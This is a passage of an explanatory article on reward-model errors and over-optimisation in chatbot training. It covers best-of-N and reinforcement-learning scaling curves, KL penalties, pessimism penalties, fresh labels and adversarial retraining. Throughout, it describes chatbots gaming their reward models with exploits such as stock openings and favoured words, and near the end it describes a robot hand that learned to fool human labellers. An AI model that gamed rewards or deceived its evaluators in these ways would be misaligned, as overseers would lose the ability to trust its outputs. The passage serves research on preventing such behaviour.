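| Has naturally occurring subtle errors | 5.0% | 12.0% | 9.6% |
| Reverses the burden of proof | 0% | 12.9% | 3.0% |

The flawed answers are fluent and closely resemble good ones, so a test for unusual text would probably miss them. They may still lie outside each model's training distribution, because detailed legal questions may be rare in general preference data. The researchers designed most of the flaws to be hard to detect, so the error rates do not measure how often reward models fail on ordinary answers. The naturally occurring errors are probably closest to ordinary use, and reward models handle them relatively well.

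The highest error rate for missing parts of a legal test, 54.3%, is about what guessing would produce, so that model may not have learned the relevant law. The highest rate for missing caveats came from GRM-Llama-3.2, which made 55 errors in 70 pairs (78.6%), nearly five standard deviations more than expected from guessing. This model systematically gives higher scores to answers without caveats. A preference for confident answers in its training data would explain this, but the test does not examine those data.

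Liu and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the reward models. For each model's weakest legal categories, they took the pairs that had fooled it and averaged the difference in activations between the flawed and good answers. When they removed the resulting directions from the final weights, the models chose the good answer more often, by 16.7 percentage points on average in one comparison. They had estimated the directions from at most 20 training pairs per category, so many of the errors must share a pattern across different questions. Removing only a general style direction, which separates long answers from short ones, lowered the result by 0.8 points, so a general preference for long, polished answers is not enough to explain these failures.

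### Telling learned cues from unconstrained scores

A reward model may overrate an answer for having a feature that people favoured in the training data, such as length or confidence, even where that feature adds nothing. It may also overrate an answer with a feature that the training pairs contained almost no information about, such as missing punctuation or long runs of repeated fragments. The score then depends on the initial weights and on whatever the network happened to learn from other examples.

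Examining the training pairs is the most direct way to tell these causes apart. A researcher edits the overrated answer to find the feature that raises its score, then looks for training pairs in which only one answer has that feature. If people chose the answer with the feature more often than its quality justifies, the reward model probably learned the preference from the data. If there are almost no such pairs, the data did little to determine how the model scores the feature. If the feature is a lack of caveats, for example, the researcher would check how often people chose a confident answer over a cautious one that was at least as good.

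Without such a count, one can train a second reward model on the same pairs with a different random seed. If both models overrate the answer, the cause is more likely a cue learned from the pairs than a score the pairs left unconstrained. If only one does, the reverse is more likely. It is better to base the second model on a different language model, because reward models with the same base could inherit the same error.

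Some answers combine both causes. Suppose a reward model has learned ten independent cues, each worth 0.41 points. An answer with all ten scores about 4.1 points higher than an equally good answer with none, so the model predicts a 98% chance that it will be preferred, even if no training answer had more than three. The combination is off-distribution, although the model learned to prefer each cue from the data. Here, a researcher can check whether the model already overrates answers with only two or three of the cues.

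## What does each answer imply for training against a reward model?

A reward model can be right about nearly every answer a chatbot normally gives and still be unsafe as the target of a large search, because the search returns whatever scores highest, however unusual it is. Zack M. Davis's 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* makes the general argument for functions an AI system uses to evaluate actions. Davis was worried about inputs outside the training distribution, but the argument also applies to errors inside it.

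The simplest search is best-of-N sampling, in which a chatbot writes N answers and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Suppose 0.1% of the chatbot's ordinary answers are bad, and the reward model scores these above all others but ranks the rest perfectly. Best-of-N then returns a bad answer whenever at least one of the N answers is bad, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^N.

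| Answers sampled (N) | KL divergence | Bad answer wins, if 1 in 1,000 is bad | Bad answer wins, if 1 in a million is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.0% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 512 | 5.2 | 40% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 99.995% | 1.0% |

These bad answers are all in-distribution, since the chatbot gives them without any search. They are also easy to miss, because a test set of 500 random answers has a 61% chance of containing none.

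The second column measures how far the selection has moved from the chatbot's usual behaviour. The KL divergence is the average, over answers from the new procedure, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For best-of-N, it is at most

log N − (N − 1)/N,

and it equals this value if no two answers tie. It grows so slowly that going from 10 answers to 1,000 adds only 4.5 nats, while the chance of a bad answer rises from 1% to 63%.

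In this example, average quality rises and then falls as the number of sampled answers grows. If the quality of good answers is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and every bad answer has a quality of −5, then the average quality is 1.47 for best-of-10, 1.90 for best-of-50, and −1.97 for best-of-1,000.

### Over-optimisation curves

Real reward models produce the same rise and fall, which researchers call over-optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, 2022) measured it on models from the GPT-3 series. Human labels are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then optimised a chatbot against a small reward model and scored its answers with the large one.

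They tested best-of-N and reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting chatbot, the quality gained was close to

d · (a − b·d) for best-of-N, and d · (a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the reward model. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/2b with a height of a²/4b, so halving b doubles both the peak and the distance at which it occurs. In the experiments, b fell smoothly as the reward models grew. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

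Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both when it improved the answers and when it made them worse, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. Some changes to a chatbot also increase KL divergence without affecting the reward model's score or the quality of the answers.

Later work also found over-optimisation in direct alignment methods, which train the chatbot on the preference pairs themselves, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also describes these methods when GPT-4 judges quality. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic curve in d fit about as well as the formula, so the exact shape is uncertain.

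Gao and colleagues expected off-distribution errors to cause most of the decline. They reasoned that ordinary noise could not. If the score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, then each extra point of score brings an expected quality gain of

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise).

With equal variances, half of every extra point of score is a real improvement in quality. This kind of noise makes the real gain smaller than the increase in score but never turns it into a loss. They suggested that a feature such as length might be correlated with quality throughout the training data but not beyond it.

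In the selection example, however, in-distribution errors alone cause a decline. These errors all fall on bad answers and push them to the top, so they are not independent noise. The rise and fall therefore does not show whether a reward model's errors are in or out of distribution.

### What staying close to the starting chatbot prevents

If the errors are off-distribution, a KL penalty should help. Training then maximises

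average score − β · KL divergence,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The exact solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(score/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

With β = 0.1, this rules out gibberish almost completely. Suppose the starting chatbot gives each token in a 2,048-token string, the length Zhang and colleagues used, a probability of 1 in 10,000. The whole string then has a probability of 10⁻⁸¹⁹². A score 26 points above normal answers, about the average gap they found for one reward model, multiplies the string's odds by about 10¹¹³, which still leaves it practically impossible.

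The same penalty does little against a common error. If one ordinary answer in 1,000 is bad and the reward model overrates it by a single point, training multiplies the odds of a bad answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so about 96% of the trained chatbot's answers are bad.

So the protection depends on how rare the error was at the start. The table gives the smallest KL divergence at which a given share of answers can be bad.

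| Bad answers at the start | 10% bad after training | 50% bad | All bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.37 | 2.8 | 6.9 |
| 1 in a million | 1.1 | 6.2 | 13.8 |
| 1 in a billion | 1.7 | 9.7 | 20.7 |

A reward model that is wrong about only one answer in 1,000 can therefore lead to a chatbot that is wrong every time, at a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the starting distribution. A low average error on that distribution guarantees little unless the limit on KL divergence is very tight. Developers also usually limit the average divergence over all prompts, so a limit of 0.5 nats would allow 5 nats on a tenth of them.

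Staying close to the starting chatbot also limits improvement, because the table applies equally to excellent answers. If the starting chatbot gives an excellent answer once in 1,000 attempts, training it to do so every time takes the same 6.9 nats. The KL divergence depends only on how the probabilities change, so it can be the same for an improvement and an exploit.

Gao and colleagues found in their experiments that a KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. Quality depended on how far the chatbot had moved from its starting point, whatever the strength of the penalty. At a given distance, the penalty raised the reward model's score but did not measurably improve quality. The researchers warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

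#### When the errors have a heavy tail

A KL penalty can also fail against extremely rare errors if they produce high enough scores. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes light-tailed errors, where very large errors are extremely rare, from heavy-tailed errors, where they are more common. It proves that with heavy-tailed errors, some chatbots get arbitrarily high scores under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the chatbot was before training.

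For example, suppose one answer in s² scores above s, for any s greater than 1. One answer in a trillion then scores above a million. If a chatbot starts giving such answers once in 1,000 times, and otherwise answers as before, its average score rises by about 1,000 or more, while its KL divergence from the original chatbot is only about 0.02 nats. If the huge scores are errors, the answers are no better than before.

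This cannot happen when scores are normally distributed. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) show in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that a shift of K nats can then raise the average score by at most σ√(2K), where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. For 0.02 nats, the limit is 0.2 standard deviations.

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models by searching for high-scoring text, and found results consistent with light-tailed errors. They warn that future sources of reward may have heavy-tailed errors, since heavy tails are common in real-world quantities.

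They also prove that when the reward model's errors are light-tailed, weakening the penalty lets the best chatbot become arbitrarily useful. This guarantee also requires that the errors not concentrate on bad answers. In the selection example, the errors can all be small, and therefore light-tailed, yet weakening the penalty leads to a chatbot that gives only bad answers.

### Lowering the scores of unusual answers

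A developer can also leave the chatbot free to move and lower the score of any answer that the reward model may be unable to judge. This approach is called pessimism. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, applied it to best-of-N sampling. They trained a small network P to reproduce the reward model's internal activations T on a chatbot's ordinary answers. P should be accurate on familiar answers and inaccurate on unfamiliar ones, so they selected answers by

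R(x, y) − λ · ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²,

where R is the reward model's score and λ is the weight of the penalty.

They trained P on a small Llama model's answers to questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They tested it on new GSM8K questions, the harder problems of MATH-500, and BIG-Bench Hard, which covers other kinds of reasoning. Each cell gives accuracy at the best number of samples, followed by accuracy at 512 samples.

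| Questions | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

The penalty prevents most of the decline on GSM8K. The selected answers were off-distribution only in the sense that they were atypical of the chatbot, since that same unmodified model generated every candidate. Best-of-512 sampling diverges from the chatbot's usual output by at most 5.2 nats. P was not trained on the reward model's training data, so the penalty does not measure distance from that data.

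The middle column makes the cause less clear. Choosing the most typical answer, without using the reward model's score, was correct more often than choosing by the reward model alone on all three sets, and more often than the combination on two. Format may explain part of this. In one example, the reward model ranked first among 1,000 candidates a long, wrong answer that lacked the final line the instructions required. The penalty moved that answer to 996th place.

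The choice of activations also matters. When Yu and colleagues had P reproduce a random network's outputs instead of the reward model's activations, accuracy at 512 samples never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0%. A more accurate P didn't help, because it could also reproduce the activations for unusual answers.

Yu and colleagues argue that an earlier method, which keeps the whole distribution of selected answers close to the usual one, is too conservative because it also blocks better answers that are slightly unusual. Their own penalty carries a similar risk, because although a typical answer is often good enough for a school mathematics problem, a new proof or an original story is atypical by nature. Bukharin and colleagues warn that penalising disagreement between reward models may add noise, because disagreement hardly tracks the quality of ordinary answers.

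### More labels and fresh labels

If the errors are in-distribution, more labels should reduce them, but large searches require very low error rates. To keep the chance of a bad answer at 1% under best-of-1,000 sampling, only about one in 100,000 answers could be a bad one that the reward model overrates. A developer would have to test about 300,000 random answers to have a 95% chance of seeing even one such error.

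Aouad and colleagues studied how the achievable quality depends on the number of comparisons M and the KL divergence K. In their theory, the gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

Once K exceeds about log M, moving further brings no more benefit. More labels therefore justify letting the chatbot move further, but only slightly.

Experiments tested the dependence on M, the number of training comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and smaller reward models trained on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. For each smaller model, they measured the best quality that best-of-N reached with up to 8,192 answers. In the main experiment, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this quality. Log M explained almost as much, at 99.0%, while √M explained 80.3% and M itself 57.1%. Returns diminish quickly under either logarithmic fit, and going from 600 comparisons to 300,000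 multiplies √log M by only 1.4.

The theory assumes that a comparison gives no information about answers outside it, but a real reward model generalises. The experiments therefore support the formula better than they support this explanation for it. They also used labels from a model, not from people.

Developers can pause training, ask people to compare the chatbot's latest answers, and retrain the reward model on those comparisons. Labeling these answers is more efficient than labeling random ones because the search for high-scoring answers also turns up the bad answers that the reward model overrates. In the selection example, ten random answers have about a 1% chance of including a bad one, while ten winners of best-of-1,000 include about six bad ones on average.

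Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of this procedure. If developers split a total distance d into k equal rounds with a new reward model for each, quality rises by an extra

b · d · log k.

Four rounds instead of one would add about 1.39·b·d. This estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It must fail when the number of rounds, k, is very large. The gain comes only from the term that makes quality decline, so fresh labels do not remove the loss from ordinary noise.

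Fresh labels should also help with off-distribution errors, because they add the chatbot's new answers to the reward model's training data. More labels on the starting chatbot's answers would not help, as with the linear classifier's unused inputs. Neither kind of label corrects a preference that the labellers share, such as one for longer answers.

### Training on answers that fool the reward model

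In adversarial training, researchers search for answers that the reward model overrates, without waiting for the chatbot to find them. Bukharin and colleagues paired each answer from their attack with a good ordinary answer to the same prompt and labelled the ordinary one as better. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked.

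In their tests with real preference data, a chatbot trained against the new reward model stayed better than its starting version for two to three times as many steps. In the tests with a larger reward model as the judge, its best quality improved only slightly, so the main benefit was a slower decline. The procedure needed no new human labels but tripled the computing time, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the chatbot worse, possibly because the attack's answers were too similar to one another.

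These results mainly concern off-distribution errors, because an error shared by both reward models in the attack would never enter the new training data.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tested retraining on exploits that a chatbot had found during ordinary training. The chatbot wrote replies for mental-health counselling, and its reward model was trained on psychologists' judgements. During training, the reward model's score kept rising, while the chatbot's score on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37.

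They collected about 15,000 pairs in which one reply showed an exploit and the other did not, and added them to about 30,000 original examples. Retraining barely changed the reward model's accuracy on test data (78.48% before, 78.61% after). A chatbot trained against the retrained model still improved at first and then declined, mostly through new exploits.

Many of the exploits were ordinary when seen alone. The share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. In a second experiment, on creative writing, nearly every story came to contain the word "galactic". A single reply that starts with "Okay" is in-distribution and harmless, so a test for unusual answers would miss the problem, which appears only across many replies. A KL limit would have to be tight to prevent it, since raising the share from 1% to 60% takes only about 2.1 nats.

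Baldo and colleagues had more success making corrections during training. Every five steps, a language model read a sample of replies and described any bad habit that the reward model seemed to favour. A second model then checked every reply and subtracted 0.5 points for each habit it found. The benchmark score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. The language model that described the habits also graded this benchmark, which might have biased the result, but the advantage was the same with a different grader. The method can correct a habit only after it has appeared in the replies.

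### Is robustness only a matter of sample efficiency?

A fragile reward model need not be a serious problem if people keep labelling the chatbot's answers. When the chatbot exploits an error, the bad answers appear among those that people judge, and the next reward model learns to score them low. The reward model has to be accurate only for answers that the current chatbot might give. On this view, poor robustness means poor sample efficiency, so developers need more human judgements to reach the same result. If larger models learn more from each judgement, the problem should shrink as models grow.

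The weak point of this argument is how many more judgements developers might need. If a chatbot can combine ten different flaws, ten corrections may be enough for a reward model that learns each flaw separately and generalises to combinations, but developers would need 1,023 if every combination required its own correction. In Baldo and colleagues' retraining experiment, correcting known exploits led to new ones, which suggests the less favourable case, but the experiment covered only one round. Bukharin and colleagues' result is more encouraging because their attack stopped working after two rounds, though a different attack might still have succeeded.

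*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, warns that a system in training may exploit a reward model faster than people can correct it. Until they do, training rewards the bad behaviour. A developer could restore an earlier version of the system after each correction and repeat the training with the corrected reward model. This would prevent the bad behaviour from building up, but would take more labels and computing.

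The FAR.AI article also points out that the risk is lower when developers use a model only to evaluate a finished system. The system then receives no training signal for fooling the evaluator. This makes the search smaller, which reduces the risk from both kinds of error. Some selection remains if developers use the results to decide which training runs to stop or change.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes a 2018 exchange in which the AI alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed about whether training can remove such errors at all. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in what a model learns. He expected that a powerful search would find them and that no realistic amount of computing power would remove them. Christiano thought that classifying every altered image correctly probably takes a larger model and more data than classifying most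 of them correctly, but that adversarial training would probably work with enough of both. Davis considers the question open but leans towards Christiano, because attacks on adversarially trained image classifiers often change what people see as well.

Wei Dai argued in a comment on the essay that this evidence is less reassuring for reward models. Changes to an image can be kept small enough that its correct label stays the same. A search over possible actions or answers has no such limit, so people would have to supply the labels, which is slow and expensive. People may also be vulnerable to adversarial examples.

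If an answer fools the labellers too, fresh labels make the problem worse. Their preference for the deceptive answer enters the training data as a correct label. The error is then in-distribution, every new reward model learns it, and neither a test for unusual answers nor a comparison with human labels will reveal it. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Their own experiments could not detect this kind of failure, because they used the large reward model's scores as the ground truth.
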